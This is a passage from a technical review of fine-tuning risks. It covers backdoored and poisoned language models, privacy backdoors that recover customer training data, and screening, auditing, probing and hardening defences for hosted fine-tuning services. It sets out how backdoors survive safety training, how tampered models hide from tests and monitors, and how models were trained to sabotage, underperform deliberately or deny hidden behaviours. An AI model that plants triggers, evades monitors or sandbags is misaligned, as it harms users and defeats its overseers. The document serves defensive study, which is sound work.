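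In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor from a chat model. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and to insert security flaws when it gave a later one. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to reliably remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. In these experiments, adversarial training, which provokes the bad behaviour and then penalises it, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer while the backdoor remained.

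The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the study shows that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, not that models develop it on their own. One likely reason is that safety training, like ordinary safety tests, mostly uses inputs without the trigger. The model already behaves as intended on those inputs, so training has little error to correct.

An attacker may not need to publish a model to plant a backdoor in one. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who can only add a small amount of text to public pre-training data and does not know how the developer will later train the model. The backdoor makes an AI agent download and run a program that the attacker controls. It survived the ordinary training that turns a model into an agent, and larger models were more vulnerable. The attacker could also change the harm after deployment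 by replacing the program.

Older attacks do not always work on newer models. In their May 2026 survey, Li and colleagues repeated representative attacks under the same conditions. Attacks that edit weights directly had succeeded on earlier models but were less effective on modern open-weight ones. Success did not rise or fall steadily with model size, although some attacks, such as those that spread backdoors between languages, failed in small models. A customer therefore can't assume that a published success rate applies to a different starting model, which may be more or less vulnerable than the models tested.

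Li and colleagues also found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another stage. A customer who trains carefully on clean data may still be exposed to a backdoor already in the model.

### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

All of the backdoors above need a trigger in the input. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) used the customer's fine-tuning as the trigger instead. Their tampered models behaved normally when released and misbehaved only after a customer fine-tuned them on harmless data.

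The attacker prepares such a model by repeatedly simulating a customer's fine-tuning. At each step, the attacker briefly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model, then adjusts the weights to be released so that the fine-tuned copy misbehaves but the released model does not. The attacker also rewards misbehaviour after small random changes to the weights, which made the effect less dependent on the exact training a customer chose. The attacker does not need the customer's data, and simulating with a general collection of instructions worked better than using the same dataset as the customer.

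In one experiment, the planted behaviour was the loss of refusals. The table gives the harmful-response rates of an ordinary Llama-3.2-3B chat model and a tampered version of it, before and after fine-tuning on four harmless datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
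| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a customer whose model complies with 90% of harmful requests might blame the fine-tuning data. This makes an attack through the starting model hard to distinguish from an accident.

Other planted behaviours were unsolicited advertising and refusal of harmless requests. After fine-tuning on mathematics, one model put a brand name in 65.3% of its answers. Refusals were harder to plant and appeared in at most about a quarter of answers. Both behaviours hardly appeared when the customer's data directly contradicted them, as general instructions and their answers did.

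Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as robust to most of the customer's choices, including LoRA, but the activation rates they measured varied widely with those choices. In the advertising test on a model with 1 billion weights, full fine-tuning on medical questions activated the behaviour in 43.6% of answers, while LoRA activated it in 8.8%. On programming data, LoRA activated it in 0.2%. Doubling the learning rate cut activation on medical questions from 43.6% to 0.6%. An attacker who publishes a popular model may be satisfied if a few customers choose vulnerable settings, but these results do not support the idea that most fine-tuning would activate the backdoor.

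The largest model in the study had 3 billion weights, because preparing the attack takes much more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning. The tampering also lowered that model's score on school mathematics from 68.5% to 56.4%. Someone who tested the file and compared its score with the one the original developer published could notice the drop.

The best protection is to test the model again after fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the misbehaviour appeared after a few hundred training steps, so a customer could catch it early. They also suggest trying to trigger the behaviour before fine-tuning by adding random noise to the weights or storing them at lower precision, which takes little compute.

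### Weaknesses that standard tests miss

A customer who tests the finished model can still miss a weakness if the test examples look like the training data. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, studied this in Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model derived from Meta's Llama 3.1. The task was to decide whether scripts in PowerShell, Microsoft's language for automating Windows, were malicious. On the standard test, Foundation-Sec was 100% accurate, compared with 95.3% for Meta's own chat version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

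Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that the models had classified correctly, changing how they looked but not what they did. Foundation-Sec missed 19 of 153 rewritten scripts, while Llama missed none.

Both models recognised malicious scripts through much the same internal pathway, with its main stages in the same layers. Fetterman showed this by copying activity between malicious and harmless scripts, and by switching off parts of the network, to find which parts affected the verdict. Security training had concentrated this inherited pathway and tied it more closely to particular command names. In the missed scripts, the pathway still responded to the malicious content, but later processing reversed its effect on the answer.

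The weakness was new, although the mechanism behind it was inherited, so a customer could not have found it by testing Llama. The comparison is imperfect because Foundation-Sec descends from Llama's base model, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had Meta's own chat training, which could account for some of the difference.

When Fetterman reworded the prompt to tell the model to judge a script's overall purpose, the model stopped missing one kind of rewritten script but began missing others. On one set of 43 scripts, the misses rose from 5 to 12.

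A more promising check compares the two models before anyone writes an evasive script. Fetterman removed the telltale command names from the models' internal input and measured how this changed their confidence that a script was malicious. For one family of scripts, Llama's confidence fell, as expected, but that of the fine-tuned model, Foundation-Sec, rose. Foundation-Sec also missed all four scripts in which Fetterman had disguised that family's telltale command in the simplest way. The check did not identify every weak family, and the evidence comes from one pair of models and only a handful of scripts in each vulnerable group. Testers can use the check to decide where to look first, but it cannot show that a model is safe.

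### Recovering a customer's fine-tuning data

A starting model can also endanger the customer's privacy. All large neural networks memorise some of their training data, even when nobody has tampered with them. An attacker can sometimes get a model to reproduce a passage from that data (data extraction) or work out whether it included a particular record (membership inference). A publisher who tampers with the starting model can make the fine-tuned model store or reveal much more of the customer's data.

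Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, built traps for individual training examples into a model's weights. The method uses a basic property of training. Take a single unit whose output is $h = w \cdot x + b$ when that number is positive, and zero otherwise. If an input $x$ activates it, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ and error $\ell$ changes its weights by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}\,x, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}$$

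The change in $w$ is a scaled copy of the input $x$, and the change in $b$ is the scale factor. The attacker knows the original values of both, so they can subtract these from the final values and divide the change in $w$ by the change in $b$ to recover $x$. In an ordinary model, thousands of later updates would mix this copy with many others. Feng and Tramèr designed each trap to switch off after capturing one example, which preserved the copy until training ended.

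In a small image classifier with 64 traps, most of the recovered pictures were indistinguishable from the originals. Some traps failed because they never switched off or because they caught two pictures at once and blended them. In larger image and text models, the researchers recovered dozens of training examples. Recovering data this way requires access to the finished weights. An attacker who could only send inputs to the finished model could still tell with 100% accuracy whether a particular record had been in the training data, and could recover whole inputs from simple models.

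Those experiments covered classifiers whose owners had fine-tuned every weight, with LoRA left for later work. A paper by Wen and colleagues with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), aimed more modestly to make membership inference more accurate, and reports that the method works on common image and language models. It recommends that developers publish checksums, short codes that show whether someone has altered a file. Checksums would expose a tampered copy but not a dishonest original publisher.

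Zhang and colleagues extended the threat to chat models that an attacker can reach only through their public interface. The publisher trains the starting model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating user messages from its training data. After a customer fine-tunes the model on private data, the same instruction makes it repeat the customer's messages instead of the publisher's. The customer's messages can be more valuable than the answers, because someone with a good set of questions can often get another model to answer them.

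The study covered four models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Without any knowledge of the customer's data, the attacker recovered at best 76.3% of 5,000 private messages word for word. This rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew every word that began a message and could draw a very large number of samples.

Comparing tampered models with clean ones separates the attack's effect from ordinary memorisation. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, the same instruction recovered 39.6% of messages from a product built on a tampered model, but at most 9.1% from one built on a clean model. Larger models leaked more. Tampering did not lower the starting model's MMLU score, so ability tests would not reveal it.

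Some popular fine-tuning tools train the model to predict the user's messages as well as the answers, and Zhang and colleagues identify this as the basis of the attack. Customers who train on the answers alone, if they can, would probably remove much of what the attack relies on, although the model can still memorise private information in the answers.

Looking for the backdoor is less reliable. A customer can ask the model to repeat its training data and see whether it does so unusually well, but this fails if the publisher chose a secret instruction unlike any natural request. Training for longer did not remove the backdoor and could even increase the leakage, because the model learned the private messages better.

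### Differential privacy

The main defence against both ordinary memorisation and tampered starting models is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single training example can affect the result. Let $M$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one example. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $R$ of possible finished models,

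$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. The number $\delta$ allows for a small chance that the limit fails, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of examples. If both were 0, the finished model would be equally likely with or without the example, so it could reveal nothing about the example.

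Suppose an attacker thinks that there is an even chance that a certain record was in the training data. Ignoring $\delta$, the attacker's confidence after studying the finished model can rise to at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

This is 73% at a budget of 1, but 99.99% at a budget of 9, where the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The budget also covers only one example, so if the same secret appears in ten examples, its effective budget is ten times as large.

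The standard training method, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, limits each example's influence and then hides what remains. For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_i$, it uses the update direction

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

Differentially private training shrinks any example's gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$, then adds random noise. The spread of the noise is proportional to $C$, so it can mask the largest contribution that one example could make. This counters the traps that Feng and Tramèr built, which depend on one example making a large and precise change. The privacy guarantee also holds for any starting model fixed before training, including a malicious one, because the proof does not rely on any assumption about the initial weights.

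Many developers nevertheless choose a large budget, which disturbs training less. The guarantee assumes a worst case in which the attacker watches every training step, and these developers expect a real attacker, who sees only the finished model, to learn much less. Feng and Tramèr showed that this reasoning fails if the starting model is untrustworthy. With their tampered models, an attacker who saw only the finished model learned almost as much as the guarantee allowed. They warned against budgets above 9, which some deployed systems have used.

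Differential privacy makes the fine-tuned model less accurate. Shrinking large gradients reduces how much the model learns from unusual examples, which may be the ones a customer wants it to learn, and the added noise makes learning from the other examples less precise. The loss of accuracy is greatest with small datasets, because there are fewer examples to average out the noise. Zhang and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced the leakage from their tampered models, but often made the models substantially less useful.

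The loss of accuracy can be small when the task is simple and the dataset is large. In 2021, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-Large to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It reached 87.8% accuracy with a privacy budget of 6.7, compared with 90.2% without privacy protection. But at that budget, the probability of a given outcome can differ by a factor of about 800 depending on whether one example was in the dataset. A customer who does not trust the publisher would need a much smaller budget, which requires more noise.

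## Screening and auditing hosted fine-tuning jobs

A provider of hosted fine-tuning can check a job before training starts, before the finished model is deployed, and while people are using the model. At each point, the provider has to find a few harmful jobs among many more ordinary ones, and every false alarm delays a paying customer.

### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how the Azure service checks the data before training and the model afterwards. When a customer imports a dataset, the service searches it for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set severity, the training job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories.

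If the data passes, Microsoft trains the model and then simulates a conversation with it, using the same approach as for its base models. The customer cannot deploy a model that produces harmful content in those four categories more often than Microsoft accepts. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails either check. When it announced the model check, Microsoft said customers whose models were blocked could revise their data or intended use and resubmit the job.

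Microsoft sets the thresholds, and customers cannot change them, regardless of the content filters they have configured for their deployed models. The service does not store the training data for these checks. It logs only whether a customer may deploy the model. This protects confidential data but leaves little evidence for anyone later investigating why a harmful model passed.

The four categories do not cover insecure code, wrong medical advice, or malware and fraud, where Qi and colleagues had found some of the largest drops in refusals. Customers can also run their own tests. Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note* describes a tool in which one GPT-4o model sends adversarial requests to the customer's application and another grades the answers.

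The documentation for the two checks lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Microsoft (2026) has since made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available with restricted access, but the documentation does not state whether the same thresholds apply to it. The data check would have less content to examine, since reinforcement datasets contain no target answers.

### Harmless data that fails and harmful data that passes

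Some legitimate products need harmful text in their training data. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked on Microsoft's support forum about a classifier whose training job kept failing. The service had flagged the validation file for violence, apparently on 70 lines. The organisation's permission to modify filters covered its deployed models but not training. It could not remove the flagged lines because the classifier had to learn from them.

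Even a very accurate filter can block many harmless datasets if a single flagged example is enough to fail a job. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless example in 10,000, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one in a harmless dataset of 10,000 examples is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

A provider can tolerate some flagged examples in a dataset, but then a few harmful ones can pass too. Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation filter on HelpSteer, a public dataset they used as harmless material, and it flagged 10.75% of the examples. In a version where 1% of the examples were harmful, the filter flagged none of the harmful ones.

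Better filters would not catch every harmful fine-tuning job, because examples that each look harmless can together produce a harmful model. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, showed this. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reached the same conclusion using training data written by an AI model. Providers therefore have to check what the examples teach in combination, usually by testing the trained model.

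Tests of the trained model can also give unstable results. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini had failed OpenAI's safety check. The customer then reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same data, settings and random seed, and it failed too. The training data was questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. A reply said that OpenAI had issued an update to prevent this from happening again. The thread shows that a change on the provider's side can block a customer who has changed nothing, though not how often this happens.

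### An AI auditor with access to both models

Egler and colleagues tested a more thorough check that runs after training and before deployment. An AI agent investigates each job and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider blocks or reviews any job that scores above a chosen threshold.

The agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could have up to six tools:

- **Data inspection:** read single training examples.
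- **Summaries:** have a smaller model read the whole dataset in chunks and report anything suspicious.
- **Questions:** send the same message to the starting model and the fine-tuned model and compare their answers.
- **Standard test:** measure the harmful-response rate on the 330 requests from the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues.
- **Tailored test:** run those requests in a form suggested by the training data, for example with a suspected trigger added.
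- **Code:** write and run short programs, mostly to encode and decode text.

The tailored test is meant to catch unsafe models that look safe in ordinary tests. For example, a model trained to answer encoded requests may still refuse the same requests in plain English, but an agent that has read the fine-tuning data can guess which prompts to try.

The researchers fine-tuned eight harmful models through OpenAI's service. Two gave harmful answers when given a particular system prompt, and two others answered encoded requests. One had learned to write insecure code, and another wrote it only after a trigger. One was trained on a mostly harmless dataset with 1% bad examples, and the last on number sequences written by a misaligned model. Of the five harmless models, two were trained on general instruction datasets, and the others on protein biology, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code that users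 had requested for teaching.

For each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows how often the agent caught the harmful models at three false positive rates.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
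| Data, questions, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions, tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, tailored test, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With the last set of tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful audits at a 1% false positive rate, more than twice as many as with the data alone or the standard test alone. It caught each of the eight attacks at least once. For the encoded attacks, it worked out the code from a few training examples, wrote a harmful request in that code, and decoded the fine-tuned model's answer. It caught the 1% of bad examples once it had summaries of the full dataset. Number sequences were the hardest to detect because the data contained no visible clue.

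The backdoored model received some of the highest scores. Egler and colleagues suspect that the agent's training data included descriptions of "sleeper agents", which helped it detect the backdoor. If so, it might do worse against a kind of attack that nobody has written about.

An audit with data inspection and questions took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. Audits with more tools cost more. Other models were weaker auditors. With the same two tools, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Much more capable models have since replaced these 2025 models, so a current auditor might score quite differently.

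### Why more tools did not always help

Extra tools made the agent more suspicious of harmless models as well as harmful ones, because it could search harder for bad behaviour and most models misbehave if someone searches hard enough. Egler and colleagues concede that a strong auditor can jailbreak a harmless model, and that the resulting misbehaviour then looks like evidence against the customer.

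Some of these false positives had a real basis. The model trained on Kashmiri occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very usefully. The agent also gave the protein model high scores because it classified the data as teaching false medical information. A provider that wants to find accidental damage, not only malicious customers, would count some of these flags as successes.

The results at low false positive rates also depend on very few audits. In the best configuration, one harmless audit in 100 reached the threshold of 9 out of 10, giving a 1% false positive rate. If a second had reached it, the researchers would have had to raise the threshold, and the agent caught only 6.2% at the stricter setting that allowed no false positives. This sensitivity probably explains most of the jump from 4.2% to 56.2% when the agent gained the ability to run code, since the same two configurations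 caught nearly the same share at a 5% false positive rate. The configuration with data, questions and the tailored test looks safer, because it caught 45.3% with no false positives.

Even if the 100 audits of harmless models were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. They were not independent, because 20 audits of the same model mostly repeat the same test. The sample for judging how the agent treats different customers is therefore closer to five than to 100. If 45% of all harmless jobs were of a kind that the agent usually flags, a random sample of five jobs would still contain none of them about 5% of the time, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. However, Egler and colleagues did not choose the five models at random and deliberately included difficult cases, so the rate on ordinary jobs could also be lower than 1%.

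Combining several audits made the agent more reliable. Ten agents audited each job separately, and another read their reports and investigated further before giving a final score. Using only data inspection and questions, this setup caught 49.4% without a false positive, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. Each audit costs about $1, so the full process would cost a little over $10 per job, roughly a tenth of the price of the average fine-tuning run.

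### Why most flags would be wrong

A 1% false positive rate sounds low, but it applies to every harmless job, and nearly all jobs are harmless. Let $\pi$ be the share of jobs that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

If 100 of 100,000 jobs are malicious, an auditor that catches 56.2% of malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate finds about 56 of them and misses the other 44. It also flags about 999 of the 99,900 harmless jobs, so only about 5% of the 1,055 flagged jobs are malicious.

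The result depends strongly on two numbers that a provider may not know well. The table uses the same detection rate throughout.

| Malicious jobs in 100,000 | False positive rate | Malicious jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 56 | 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 562 | 990 | 36% |

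If 100 of 100,000 jobs are malicious, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056%, or one harmless job in 1,800, for half of the flags to be right. To show with 95% confidence that an auditor had reached that level, a provider would need to test it on more than 5,000 different harmless jobs without a false alarm. The published test used five harmless models. Providers could run the larger test on their own past jobs, which outside researchers cannot do.

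A provider that rejected every flagged job would turn away about 18 honest customers for each malicious one. The flags are still useful for deciding which jobs to review, because a flagged job is about 50 times as likely to be malicious as an average one. At half an hour per job, a person would need about 530 hours to review the 1,055 flagged jobs, compared with 50,000 hours for all 100,000. During the review, the provider could hold back deployment, ask the customer what the model is for, or release the model with closer monitoring.

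A second automatic check would reduce the work further but let more malicious jobs escape. Suppose it caught half of the malicious jobs that reached it, wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, and made its mistakes independently of the first check. About 28 malicious and 10 harmless jobs would remain flagged, but 72 of the original 100 malicious jobs would have escaped. In practice, two AI auditors would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would help less than this.

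Some evidence suggests that a person and an auditing agent work well together. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before deployment. A human working with an agent identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the sabotaging models had not learned to hide their behaviour, and five models are again too few to estimate a false positive rate.

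### Getting a model to describe its own training

An auditor that sends messages to a model has to guess what might trigger its bad behaviour. Auditing would be easier if the model could report what it had learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter to make models do this in *Introspection Adapters*.

They first fine-tuned several hundred copies of the same starting model, each with a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks or making errors only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one adapter that, when added to any of these copies, made it describe its own behaviour. If $\theta$ stands for the starting weights, $\Delta_i$ for the change that gave copy $i$ its behaviour and $A$ for the adapter, training looked for

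$$\max_{A} \; \sum_{i,k} \log p\left(y_{ik} \mid x_{ik};\; \theta + \Delta_i + A\right)$$

where $x_{ik}$ is a general question about the model's habits and $y_{ik}$ is a correct description of the planted behaviour. Because the same $A$ has to work for every copy, it cannot just memorise one answer. A second round of training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. The provider can then attach the adapter to a customer's fine-tuned model and ask the same kind of question.

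To test the adapter on hosted fine-tuning attacks, Shenoy and colleagues made nine models that answered encoded harmful requests and otherwise behaved normally. The adapter had not been trained on anything similar. Another model condensed the nine models' reports about their own behaviour into five guesses, and a test succeeded if any of the five was right. The average success rate was 57.8%, and the method identified the behaviour of seven of the nine models at least once in five attempts. The reports mentioned complying with harmful requests but not the encoding.

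This figure and the 56.2% of Egler and colleagues measure different things, though they are almost the same. Shenoy and colleagues gave no false positive rate for the encoded attacks, and the method would produce five guesses about a harmless model too. They also acknowledge that the adapter often falsely reports behaviours, usually ones from its own training, when a model has none of them. In a separate test, the adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that underperformed on purpose, and in 15.8% of answers from models that did not. A provider could use such a report as a lead for further testing, but not as a reason to block a job.

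Some other results were more encouraging. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models that had learned to deny their hidden behaviours, an investigating agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. In a family of smaller models, accuracy on new behaviours similar to those in the training set rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% at 14 billion, so the method might work better on the large models that providers host.

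The provider needs access to the weights and many models with known behaviours, all made from the starting model that customers use. Preparing these models takes a lot of resources, but checking each new job afterwards takes few. The method is worse at detecting faults that were already in the starting model. Models reported two behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning had added them after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when the behaviours were already in the starting model. Shenoy and colleagues did not test models that an attacker had trained to mislead the adapter.

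### Comparing a model with its starting version

*CANARY*, a method from June 2026, compares internal activity instead of asking questions. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, sends the same 10 to 30 prompts through the starting model and the fine-tuned one and records the activity of a middle layer at the last token. The difference, $\Delta h(x) = h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{start}}(x)$, mixes changes in writing style with changes in meaning. A sparse autoencoder trained on the starting model separates it into features, and the method discards those linked to style. The score is the squared size of what remains:

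$$S(x) = \lVert \widehat{\Delta h}(x) \rVert^2$$

A high average score suggests harmful training data. The provider needs a trusted starting model, an autoencoder for that model, and scores from harmless fine-tuning jobs for comparison, but it does not need labelled examples of harm or have to generate answers.

In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters on medical advice, some of it harmful. The method separated contaminated models from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen contaminated model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Harmless changes of style and random text did not raise a model's score.

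The abstract reports the perfect result at 1% for four kinds of model, but the detailed figures at that level cover only the smallest. At 5%, three of the four models reached at least 0.95 and the other about 0.82. All four had 2 billion parameters or fewer. Parekh leaves models with 70 billion or more for later work but expects the same separation, based on a formula in which the score rises in proportion to the share of harmful data. The measurements do not fit that formula well, because the gap between clean and contaminated models was nearly the same at 1% as at 20%.

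Small LoRA adapters reduced the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh considers this a minor weakness because such an adapter also limits how much harm an attacker can plant. Earlier studies give reason to doubt that such adapters limit harm, since in them LoRA adapters removed nearly all refusals from models with up to 70 billion weights.

The proposed alarm threshold would wrongly flag up to 2.5% of clean models. If 100 of 100,000 jobs were malicious, a detector that caught them all would also flag about 2,500 harmless jobs at the 2.5% rate, so only about 4% of the flagged jobs would be malicious. Customers' jobs also differ from one another much more than the medical datasets in the experiment do, which could make the scores of harmless jobs more variable and force the provider to set a higher threshold.

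*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) makes a similar comparison without looking inside either model. It gives the starting model and the fine-tuned model a list of candidate tasks, compares the probabilities they assign to the next word, and searches their answers for biased content on the tasks where those probabilities differ most. It worked on more than 200 models, with few false positives on clean ones. A company that bought a fine-tuned model could also use the method if it had access to the starting model. The method covers only the listed tasks, and it can mistake words the model learned from a harmless job for planted bias. An attacker who knows the procedure can also try to evade it.

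### Monitoring the model in use

If a harmful model passes every earlier check, the provider can still examine the requests sent to that model. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to do this for models that had learned to answer encoded harmful requests.

The first was an ordinary content filter. The second was a separate AI model that the customer had not fine-tuned, told to watch for encoded text. The third was the fine-tuned model itself, which can read the encoding but may also have learned from the attacker to give false answers about it. The last was a probe that read the fine-tuned model's internal activity at the end of a request. The researchers trained the probe on activity from several harmless and harmful versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so that it would work on versions not used in training.

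The table shows the share of harmful requests that each monitor caught across seven encodings, from the worst to the best result, and its accuracy on models fine-tuned for harmless purposes.

| Monitor | Encoded harmful requests caught | Accuracy on harmless fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 0–0.2% | 65.9–99.8% |
| Separate AI model | 45.8–100% | 83.0–99.7% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 87.4–99.9% | 86.0–99.9% |
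| Probe | 96.8–100% | 99.6–100% |

Youstra and colleagues summarise the probe's accuracy as over 99%, which is true of six of the seven encodings. On the seventh, which the probe was not trained on, it caught 96.8%, while the separate model caught everything. The probe's main advantage is that it did not do very badly on any encoding. It also adds little computation, because the fine-tuned model has to process the request anyway. The separate model dates from 2024, and newer models may well read encoded text better.

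A provider could refuse requests with a very high probe score and send those in a middle range for review. But this check runs on every request rather than once per job, so an error rate of 0.4%, the probe's weakest result on harmless fine-tuned models, would mean 4,000 wrong decisions per million requests.

The benchmark has no harmless encoded requests for the models that learned an encoding. The probe may therefore have learned partly to recognise encoding instead of harm, and could raise false alarms when a customer has a legitimate reason to use an unusual format. A probe trained only on plain text was poor at detecting encoded requests, but adding one family of encodings to its training data improved it greatly.

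The probe also relies on the fine-tuned model's internal activity, which the attacker can influence through the training data. Youstra and colleagues did not test attackers who try to hide from the probe. However, new probes still worked after they removed the first 100 independent directions that earlier probes had used, which showed that information about harm was spread widely through the model. An attacker might therefore find it difficult to hide all of it, but a provider that ran only one probe could still miss harm that showed up along other directions.

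## Training methods that preserve or restore protections

A provider can change the training so that harmful data does less damage, or repair each model before a customer uses it, so it does not have to rely on finding every harmful fine-tuning job. These methods work only if whoever runs the training applies them, so they suit hosted services and careful developers.

Most published results on a method come from its developers or from researchers comparing it with their own. Independent tests are rarer and have often found smaller benefits.

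### Hardening a model before fine-tuning

Vaccine (2024) and Booster (2025) change the safety training a provider does before any customer fine-tunes the model. Newer papers, such as *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), still use both as standard baselines.

Vaccine assumes that harmful fine-tuning damages a model by shifting its internal activity. According to *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm finds, for each safety example, the direction $g$ in which changing a layer's activity $h$ would most increase the model's error. It then replaces $h$ with $h + \rho\, g/\lVert g \rVert$, where $\rho$ sets the size of the shift, and trains the model to refuse despite the shift.

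Booster works on the weights instead. At each step it simulates a small harmful update, which would change the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and then minimises

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta')\right]$$

$L_{\text{safe}}$ is the error on example refusals and $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the error on harmful answers, so the bracket is the progress an attacker would make in one step. Suppose a harmful update would cut the error on harmful answers from 3.0 to 2.0. Booster pushes the model towards weights from which an update of the same size would cut it only to 2.9. The attacker then needs more data or more training.

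Akram and colleagues combined Booster and Vaccine in September 2026. The combination takes about four times as much computation per step as ordinary safety training, but the provider does this training only once, and customers' fine-tuning jobs run as before. They trained versions of Llama-2-7B with Booster, Vaccine and both, then fine-tuned each on 500 harmful examples. Before fine-tuning, every version refused all ten test requests. Afterwards, the Booster version refused 50%, the Vaccine version 30% and the combined version 20%. However, the combined version's answers scored lowest for harmful content on OpenAI's moderation tool (0.315, against 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine).

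The researchers see a possible trade-off between firmer refusals and less harmful answers, but the evidence is weak. When they trained the combination a second time with the same settings, it refused 40% of the requests, up from 20% the first time. They also had no undefended model for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how much any of the three methods helped.

### Mixing in safety examples

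The simplest protection during fine-tuning is to add examples of refusals to the customer's data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights and Falcon 7B on 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. None of the models had been through safety training before this.

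Without safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers reviewed. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, or roughly 3% of the data, made the answers much less harmful and hardly changed scores on three standard ability tests. Examples of refusing harmful requests phrased as questions ("How do I ...?") protected less well against requests phrased as instructions ("Write a guide to ...").

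Too many safety examples made the model refuse to answer harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. With 2,000 examples, it was overly cautious on more than half of 50 such questions. A provider that measured only the rate of harmful responses would have judged this version the best.

Lisa, a method from 2024, alternates between training on safety examples and on the customer's data, and penalises the model for drifting too far between phases. Three groups other than its developers have compared it with ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues mixed 200 harmful examples into a set of 2,000. Lisa lowered the harmful-response rate of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 89.0% to 78.5%, and that of a 4-billion-weight Qwen chat model from 90.0% to 77.5%, without reducing accuracy on the customer's task. It helped on all five models, but each still answered most harmful requests.

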